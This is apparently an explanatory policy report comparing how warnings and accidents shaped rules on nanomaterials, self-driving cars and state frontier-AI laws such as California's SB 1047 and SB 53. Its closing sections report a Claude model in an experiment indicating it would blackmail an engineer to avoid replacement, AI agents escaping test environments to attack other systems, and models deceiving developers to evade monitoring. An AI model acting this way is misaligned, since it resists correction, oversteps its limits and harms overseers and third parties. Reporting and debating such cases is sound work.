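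Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered following Berkeley. In January 2007 its council asked the city manager to recommend an ordinance, according to a memo from the Wisconsin Legislature. The Cambridge Public Health Department instead proposed that the city find out which laboratories and firms were using nanomaterials and encourage them to share safe practices. Thirty years earlier, the city had made the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA into local law. The health department could not do the same for nanomaterials because no agency had yet written a standard for them.

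The European cosmetics regulation went further. Manufacturers must write "(nano)" after the name of any nanomaterial on the label, roughly as the British academies had suggested in 2004. For many of these ingredients, they must also send safety data to the European Commission six months before the product goes on sale, which gives officials time to consult scientists.

The notification duty narrowly survived an attempt to remove it. In July 2025 the Commission proposed dropping it as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of chemical rules. EU governments objected, and a European Parliament committee sided with them in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026). European Parliament's *Chemicals* explains that the compromise reached that June kept notification before sale but ended the six-month wait. Parliament approved it in October by 477 votes to 59, and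 ministers followed in November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), publication was expected before the end of the year. Once the law applies, a company will be able to notify the Commission shortly before it starts selling a product, so officials may have no time to check it first.

France's nanomaterial register, which covers far more than cosmetics, came out of the "Grenelle" environmental negotiations that the government opened in 2007. According to PréventionBTP's *Article R523-13 du code de l'environnement* (2023), anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare it by 1 May of the next year. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden later created registers too. The French register is still in use, and in February 2026 Anses, the country's food and environmental safety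 agency, published its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) on how a newer European definition of nanomaterials would affect it.

All these rules came without an accident, as we would expect if warnings bring regulation, but most came slowly. The European cosmetics regulation came more than seven years after the ETC Group's first call, and the American reporting rule more than fourteen years after it. By comparison, the federal ban on CFC aerosols took three and a half years. The nanotechnology rules are also much milder and mostly require companies to provide information. Part of the reason is that "nanomaterials" covers hundreds of substances with little in common except their size, whereas the ozone warning concerned a single group of chemicals.

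### The American voluntary programme

The EPA asked companies for information before it required any. In January 2008 it opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. Under the program's basic part, companies would send what they already knew about their materials, and under the in-depth part they would help produce new test data. Staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly.

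EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives results up to 8 December 2008. By then, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and seven more had promised to report. Most described how they used their materials and what precautions they took, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the particles in the environment. Only four companies had joined the in-depth part of the program. Britain had started a similar scheme in September 2006 and received 11 submissions in more than two years.

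The EPA called its programme successful so far, but conceded that about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had apparently gone unreported. That figure is uncertain because it relies heavily on a commercial database that included foreign suppliers and did not distinguish products from research samples. Counting chemicals instead of individual materials gives a more cautious estimate. The agency identified 91 existing chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, and the submissions covered 28 of them. The agency learned least about the materials' toxicity, the concern that had prompted the warnings.

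The programme may have delayed a binding rule. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained that a diverse group of advisers had told the EPA years earlier to prepare mandatory reporting as a backstop and to limit the basic part of the programme to six months. The agency did neither. But the poor response to the programme also strengthened the case for a rule. In the interim report the EPA said it would consider using its power to demand information under section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, and it issued the 2017 rule under that section. The programme probably did not cause most of the delay, because it ended around the beginning of 2010 and the agency did not propose the rule until April 2015.

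According to the Federal Register notice (2017), companies must report each material's identity, production volume, uses, likely exposures and any existing safety data, but they do not have to run tests. The EPA said it was not assuming nanoscale materials to be harmful as a class, and it declined to publish an inventory of them. It expected the rule to cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. The EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (updated August 2025) gives the rule's effective date as 14 August 2017, three months later than planned.

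### Why Europe wrote specific rules

The United States was regulating some nanomaterials long before 2017. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, which the agency can then restrict. The EPA has reviewed more than 160 such notices for nanomaterials since 2005. It has required companies to give workers respirators and gloves, limit releases and run tests, so companies sometimes faced stricter requirements under the 1976 law than the 2017 rule imposes.

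However, the EPA decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular identity, not its particle size. Carbon nanotubes count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite. Nanoscale silver is still silver, so it did not need review as a new chemical. The academies had wanted to close this gap, but the 2017 rule closed it only partly, by requiring information about existing chemicals.

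Public distrust is one likely reason Europe went further. Scientific American's *Nanotech* noted that some of the groups that had raised the alarm over GM foods were turning to nanotechnology, and European politicians had just seen how effective such a campaign could be. The EU was also already rewriting its cosmetics legislation in 2008 and 2009, which let members of the European Parliament add the nanomaterial clauses to a proposal that had none. Congress did not overhaul the American chemicals law until 2016. In the meantime, the White House told agencies to judge nanomaterials case by case, on scientific evidence.

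The timing of the legislation is better documented than the influence of public distrust, though distrust may explain why the members of Parliament acted. People on both sides of the Atlantic had heard the same warnings, and their rules differed less than they appear to. The European Commission also maintained in 2008 that REACH, its general chemicals law, already covered nanomaterials, and specific requirements for them under that law applied only from 2020.

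### Whether grey goo hurt the practical warning

Some people who worried about nanoparticles had reason to fear that grey goo would make them look ridiculous. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* covered Joy, Crichton and the ETC Group in one story, although the group had called for a moratorium because particles might be toxic. The ETC Group had encouraged the confusion by also campaigning against molecular manufacturing. The article is fair evidence that journalists mixed up the two warnings, but only weak evidence that the confusion affected the law. No regulator seems to have rejected a rule about particles because other people believed in nanobots. If grey goo did discredit the toxicologists, the effect seems to have been brief, since by July 2004 the ETC Group itself was reporting in *Nanotech* (2004) that people in Europe and North America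 were openly discussing the health risks, in sharp contrast to a year before.

The British study is the best evidence that the speculative warning helped. The government commissioned it within months of *Prey* and the newspaper stories about Prince Charles, and the academies recommended precautions against particles. But the ETC Group was campaigning about particles in the same months, and ministers were already nervous because of GM food, so they might have ordered the study anyway. There is weaker evidence that the grey goo scare brought in money for safety research. The American share was only about 3 percent in the years after the scare and rose later, when toxicologists had more results to show. In December 2006, Berkeley's Community Environmental Advisory Commission was still asking the city to lobby for a guaranteed percentage (*Manufactured Nanoparticle Health and Safety Disclosure*).

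The grey goo warning probably did not shape what the rules say, though it may have affected when they arrived. Berkeley, the EU, France and the EPA all wrote rules about substances, and none of these rules mentions machines that copy themselves. Toxicologists had their own reasons for concern, including decades of research on asbestos and fine soot, and they would have gone on publishing if Joy had never written his essay. They might have brought about the same rules just as soon without him. But a scare can draw officials' attention to a subject without affecting what the law says, and every country that regulated nanomaterials had heard both warnings, so none can be compared with a country that heard only the toxicologists.

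## Self-driving cars: whether advocates or accidents moved the rules

Engineers warned about self-driving cars before the cars injured and killed people on public roads. We can therefore check whether officials acted when they were warned or when people were hurt, which we could not do for recombinant DNA or nanotechnology.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate how people use them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors. Manufacturers certify their own cars without waiting for approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. States license drivers, register cars and write traffic laws. Software that drives a car blurs this division because it is part of the vehicle but does the work of a licensed driver.

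### The first laws

Industry lobbying, rather than warnings or accidents, produced the first laws. Google was already testing cars on public roads and wanted legal certainty, so it lobbied Nevada, which passed the first state law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011. California followed in 2012, and its governor signed the bill at Google's headquarters.

This seems to fit Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for themselves, but California later wrote rules that Google had not asked for. From September 2014, companies needed a permit to test their cars, $5 million of insurance, and a system for reporting collisions to the state. In 2015 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed requiring a licensed driver in every car, which would have kept Google's prototype without a steering wheel off the roads. Google objected, and the rules that the state approved in February 2018 let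 companies apply to run cars with nobody inside, while still requiring permits and collision reports.

### The federal bills of 2017

Many federal standards are written for cars with a human driver, so a car without a brake pedal violates them. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 of each manufacturer's vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed by voice vote in September 2017, would have raised that limit to 25,000 in the first year and eventually to 100,000. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, would have raised it to 15,000 at first and later to 80,000.

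Both bills would also have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated cars. States already could not contradict a federal standard, but none existed for automated driving, so they were free to write their own rules. The bills would have ended that freedom before NHTSA had written any replacement rules.

A Senate committee approved AV START in October 2017. Its sponsors hoped to avoid a long debate, but that required every senator's consent, and Dianne Feinstein and a few other Democrats refused. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and other safety groups were campaigning against the bill's exemptions and its preemption of state rules. On 14 March 2018, five Democratic senators complained to the sponsors that the bill would block state safety rules even if federal ones were never issued. They also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people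 into private arbitration, as did trial lawyers.

Four days later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Her death made the bill harder to pass, but the bill already had opponents. The sponsors' last attempt failed that December.

Measured by statutes passed, safety advocates slowed regulation, since Congress had passed no law on self-driving cars by 2018 and still has not. But the failure of these bills also preserved existing protections, because the safety standards still applied, the exemption limit stayed at 2,500 vehicles, and California kept its permits.

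Both bills would have required developers to send NHTSA a report on how they had addressed safety, and the public lost that when neither became law. Under the Senate bill, however, NHTSA could not have made companies wait while it reviewed these reports, so they would have helped mainly if the agency had used them to find defects later.

Blocking the bill was also easier for the campaigners than passing a strict law, which would have taken a majority in both chambers. The bill needed unanimous consent, so a handful of senators was enough to stop it. The campaigners' success in 2018 is good evidence that advocates can block a permissive law, but it doesn't show much about whether they could have won a protective one.

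### What officials did after accidents

The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee supposed to be watching the road was looking at a phone.

Arizona's governor, who had courted the industry, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Otherwise the rules hardly changed. California's new rules for cars with nobody inside took effect on schedule, two weeks after the crash. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make safety assessments compulsory, but NHTSA kept them voluntary.

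In June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death, NHTSA imposed the first important federal requirement when it ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covered automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, in which software steers and controls speed but a human must keep watching. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency had previously received few timely crash reports, and that these varied by manufacturer.

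Tesla's crashes probably did more than Herzberg's death to prompt the order, and a new president had also taken office five months earlier. The NTSB had already recommended in September 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, that NHTSA require companies to report crashes and the miles driven with automation switched on. NHTSA eventually required the crash reports, but companies still do not have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone.

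Officials moved much faster in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, calling the cars an unreasonable risk and accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

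City officials had been warning about robotaxis for months, mostly because the cars got in the way of fire engines. In August 2023, another state agency had overruled them by three votes to one and let Cruise and its rival Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, expand their paid services. This is one of the clearest examples in this history of an accident moving regulators after warnings had failed to.

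But the DMV could act in three weeks because it already had permits to suspend. In 2024, NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from reports required under the 2021 order. If the 2017 bills had passed, Cruise could have argued that California was regulating the performance of its cars, a power the bills reserved for the federal government. Cruise might have lost, since the bills left licensing and registration to the states.

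### Whether the critics had asked for these measures

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, told a Senate committee in March 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use. She wanted NHTSA to lead much more rigorous testing. The agency did not require such tests then or after Herzberg's death two years later. Cummings became an adviser to NHTSA in October 2021, after it issued the reporting order.

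Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, promoted the "safety case", a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. He was the main technical author of UL 4600, a voluntary standard published in 2020 that sets out what a developer's argument should cover. The federal bills now centre on safety cases.

Both critics had proposed serious measures before officials took them up, but officials responded to the accidents with other measures, mainly permit suspensions and crash reports. California had been using both kinds of rule for years. Advocacy for crash reporting came largely from the NTSB, a government body that wrote its recommendations because of an accident. This makes it hard to credit either advocates or accidents alone, and fits the view that an accident helps a proposal that already exists.

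### The rules in late 2026

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, NHTSA eased the reporting order, though some people had expected the agency to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the new version dropped the one-day reporting deadline and gives companies five days to report the most severe crashes. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised.

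The order therefore survived a change of party, unlike President Biden's order on AI. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the eased version and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It estimated that companies would spend about 19,200 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,300. It again refused to collect mileage, saying the order was designed to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

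More mishaps led to more proposed rules. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA now wants to define and test the skills an automated car must have, and to finish the rule before Trump's term ends. The Office of Management and Budget describes the plan as a search for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", which is roughly what Cummings had wanted ten years earlier. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, responded to similar incidents with a bill on how robotaxis should behave around emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

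NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. It withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In Congress, a new SELF DRIVE Act would require every manufacturer to maintain a safety case. A House Committee on Energy and Commerce memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), lists the skills the safety case would have to cover, including responding to emergency vehicles and school buses. In exchange, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It is less clear whether a state could still suspend a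 company's permit to carry passengers.

The bill appears to adopt Koopman's idea, but the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, testified that an early draft would have let companies put cars into commercial use without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. It also complained that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, so if nobody checks the safety cases that companies write, the rule will keep the name advocates gave it without most of the content they wanted.

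The industry's lobby group supports the bill and unions have resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A subcommittee approved it in February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her name and voted no, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. A separate draft would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, though Congress had not yet passed a law.

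Legislation on automated trucks has got further. In May 2026 another House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that would make manufacturers show that their automated trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones, and would require a human on board when a truck carries hazardous materials. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the terms, although, despite the title, only the committee had passed the bill. Safety groups still object that it would bring untested vehicles onto the roads quickly. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners petitioned the Democrats to start again after the party won the House in November, but its likely committee chair refused.

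California has meanwhile kept tightening its rules. It still requires separate permits for testing and for commercial service. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also provide a hotline for emergency crews and keep their cars out of areas officials have closed. The law addresses complaints San Francisco's firefighters were making before the Cruise crash, but legislators passed it only after the crash.

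### Britain legislated without an accident

In early March 2018, days before Herzberg's death, the British government asked the Law Commissions, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the law on automated vehicles. The commissions held three rounds of consultation and reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024.

The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The government must authorise a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving, and companies commit an offence if they withhold or falsify safety information. The person in the driving seat is not liable for how the car drives itself.

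Britain passed a strict law although no self-driving car had killed anybody there, and it didn't need a public campaign to do so. Ministers started the review largely because they wanted the industry to grow and thought legal uncertainty would hold it back. Nevada had similar reasons in 2011. The British were also able to learn from American mistakes, and their offence of withholding safety information would fit the Cruise case well.

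But the law was slow to take effect. In 2025 the government was planning pilot services for spring 2026 and full implementation for the second half of 2027. By then Americans will have been riding in driverless taxis for years under state permits and a federal reporting order, without any federal statute.

### Whether caution costs lives

Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads. If automated cars are safer, keeping them off the roads means that people die in crashes the cars would have avoided. Nobody can identify these people, so no group campaigns for them. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) argues that the main obstacle to safer cars is an industry that profits when people get hurt. Trial lawyers do have an interest in keeping human drivers but, as with Weyerhaeuser and the spotted owl, this interest does not prove that they caused the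 delay.

Waymo's safety figures are good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

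Waymo's advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the good results. Comparisons are also difficult because good data on automated cars are harder to find than data on human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in a criticism of the study, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. Waymo's advantage might be smaller than reported, but it is large enough that these problems seem unlikely to erase it.

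Deaths are harder to compare than injury crashes. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles would normally bring about three deaths, and one more or one fewer would change the comparison a great deal. It is reasonable to infer that cars with far fewer injury crashes will also kill fewer people, but 271 million miles is too few to confirm it.

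Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' cars are safe. According to Bode, NHTSA was investigating in September 2026 whether Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal standards. Waymo built its record while it had to hold permits and report crashes, and the two companies with the most notorious accidents, Uber and Cruise, have given up developing robotaxis. We therefore cannot infer from Waymo's figures how safe the whole industry would have been without those rules.

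Blocking the federal bills probably led to few additional deaths. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and brake pedals, so they never needed an exemption, and the company expanded across several states while Congress was deadlocked. The higher exemption limit would have mattered more to companies such as Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls and which won its exemption only in the summer of 2026.

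Caution has greater drawbacks where the law bans driverless taxis altogether. Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that a bill to allow them in Washington, D.C., failed in a council committee on 12 November 2026. Collins (2026) writes in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that jobs were at issue as well as safety.

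Suppose robotaxis would have replaced 10 million miles of human driving there each year. At the IIHS's average human rate, those miles produce about 41 crashes. Robotaxis would prevent about 14 of them if they did as well as in San Francisco, or 31 if they did as well as in Phoenix. At the national death rate, human drivers covering those miles would kill somebody about once every eight years, so the harm from each year of delay would be mostly injuries and damaged cars. That harm would grow with the number of miles, and a city that waited until robotaxis could replace most of its driving would suffer far more of it.

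## State AI laws, 2024 to 2026: what advocates won and who shaped the text

Advocates worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had a harder task than the groups that blocked the self-driving car bills, because they needed state legislatures to pass new restrictions. In 2024 they got a strict bill through California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a much weaker one, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. By November 2026 his administration was recommending shutdown requirements like those in the bill he had vetoed.

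### The two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 passed in August 2024 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The comparison below uses the final texts from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

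| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train, and of some expensive modified versions | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Testing | Developers must test whether a model could cause critical harm, and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers must publish their own method of assessing and reducing risk, follow it, and summarise the results |
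| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down every copy they control before training starts | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent and yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the state may sue for damages | No new duty of care |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; mostly for incidents that have hurt somebody |
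| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of, for example, a biological attack with mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. SB 53 lets each large company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company has to publish its method and follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company with a lax method can comply.

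The penalties also differ widely. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that must publish a safety framework.

SB 1047's large penalties applied only if a violation had injured somebody, harmed or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A late amendment restricted when the attorney general could sue, and Brookings described it as the most significant change to the bill. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing report even if nobody has been hurt. Large companies must also normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally, whereas SB 1047 would have required a yearly statement.

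### The veto and "trust but verify"

*SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) quotes at length from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people were using a model for anything risky. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

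SB 53 does not address Newsom's first two objections. It has the same computing threshold, applies regardless of how people use a model, and adds a revenue threshold that limits its main duties to even fewer companies. The difference is that it requires less of the companies it covers. So either Newsom cared most about evidence, or the lighter duties made the other flaws easier to accept.

After the veto, he asked three experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the group's report, published in June 2025. Under its approach, which became known as "trust but verify", the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they know the most about their models. It also requires them to disclose their evidence, and outsiders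 check their claims.

The group recommended independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report dangers that don't violate any law. According to coverage on Slashdot, the group avoided some of SB 1047's most divisive provisions, including the shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch".

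SB 53 kept more of the trust than of the verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the clauses that Wiener cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". He also:

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
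- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- removed the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers;
- barred cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

### Whether the failed bill prepared the way

SB 1047 arguably made SB 53 possible. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which would have made it awkward to do nothing the following year. He also commissioned the report that Wiener based the new bill on. Much of the text carried over, including the computing threshold and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

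SB 1047 also made its successor, SB 53, look moderate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told legislators that it supported SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047. It praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates."

On the other hand, a disclosure bill might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one, in which case asking for too much delayed the advocates by a year. The large companies had already accepted the basic idea. Fortune (2024) noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on managing AI risks, which SB 1047 would have made legally binding. Still, SB 1047 seems more likely to have helped, because Newsom's promise and the working group both resulted directly from the veto. But nobody can tell whether a modest bill in 2024 would have led to the same result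 sooner.

It is easier to show that advocates took part. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode Justice, founded by young activists, and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project joined them for SB 53. Supporters of SB 53 included alignment researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as trade unions and children's groups.

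The researchers' warnings also reached legislators. The committee's analysis cites the extinction statement and describes several experiments. In one, researchers told a Claude model that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The analysis adds that experts disagree about how serious such behaviour is. This is good evidence that the warnings supplied the reasons for the bill, though it doesn't show how many votes they changed.

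SB 53 therefore fits the view that public warnings lead to laws even without an accident. The advocates had no disaster to point to in September 2025. They got much less than they had asked for.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which the committee quotes, describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if officials wait for better evidence and AI suddenly becomes much more capable, it may be too late to protect anybody.

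Disclosure laws are meant to make the dilemma less painful. A simplified example shows when they do. Suppose legislators think there is a 25 percent chance that a danger is real. A strict rule would cost 40 and would prevent harm worth 100 if the danger is real. Passing it now is worth 0.25 × 100 − 40 = −15 on average, so they would do better to pass nothing. Now suppose a disclosure law costs 2 and reveals within a year whether the danger is real, so that they pass the strict rule only if they need it. That is worth

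0.25 × (100 − 40) − 2 = 13.

Starting with disclosure is worth less if harm arrives quickly. If half of the harm happens before the strict rule takes effect, starting with disclosure is worth only 0.25 × (50 − 40) − 2 = 0.5. If legislators also think the danger is 60 percent likely, adopting the strict rule immediately is worth 20, while starting with disclosure is worth 4. People who expect AI to advance suddenly therefore have reason to find a law like SB 53 inadequate, even if they accept every argument against premature regulation.

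The example also depends on the disclosures revealing the truth. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes producing evidence for later policy as a main purpose of the law. That evidence is needed because the documents that companies publish with their models vary widely in detail. But under SB 53 companies choose what to test, and they may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The law is compulsory, unlike the EPA's nanomaterials programme, but as with Berkeley's nanoparticle ordinance, a company that does not look for a danger will have little to disclose.

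SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. That bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting in 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047. It would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

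Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version is much more like SB 53. It has no ban on release, and its maximum penalties are lower, at $1 million and $3 million. It still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee the companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement also disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, still put the signed act on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI legislation.

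Illinois copied most of SB 315's content from California and New York, but added a requirement for independent annual audits. The bill passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate almost unanimously in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the audits and the safety frameworks. The audits that Wiener dropped would have started two years later.

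The auditors must be experts in frontier AI safety with no financial conflicts of interest, as Greenberg Traurig explains, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report. The auditors mainly check whether the company has obeyed the act and its own framework. They have no minimum safety standard to hold the company to, even if its framework is weak. Akerman compares the law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose what they know and leaves the public to judge.

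The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws look intentionally coordinated. Some advocates surely hoped for that, but ordinary copying would produce the same pattern, because legislators in Illinois could read the other two laws before writing their own. The idea has also crossed party lines. Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a similar bill in 2025.

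### What happened in SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state does not have to produce its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027, so the public cannot yet judge how well the reporting works. *Trust but Verify* still discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, all of which strongly affect what the law achieves.

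Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. Some attacks went unnoticed for months. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

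SB 53 probably did not require companies to report many of these incidents. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Wiener had narrowed the definition a year earlier to satisfy opponents. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have exposed attacks that the companies had missed.

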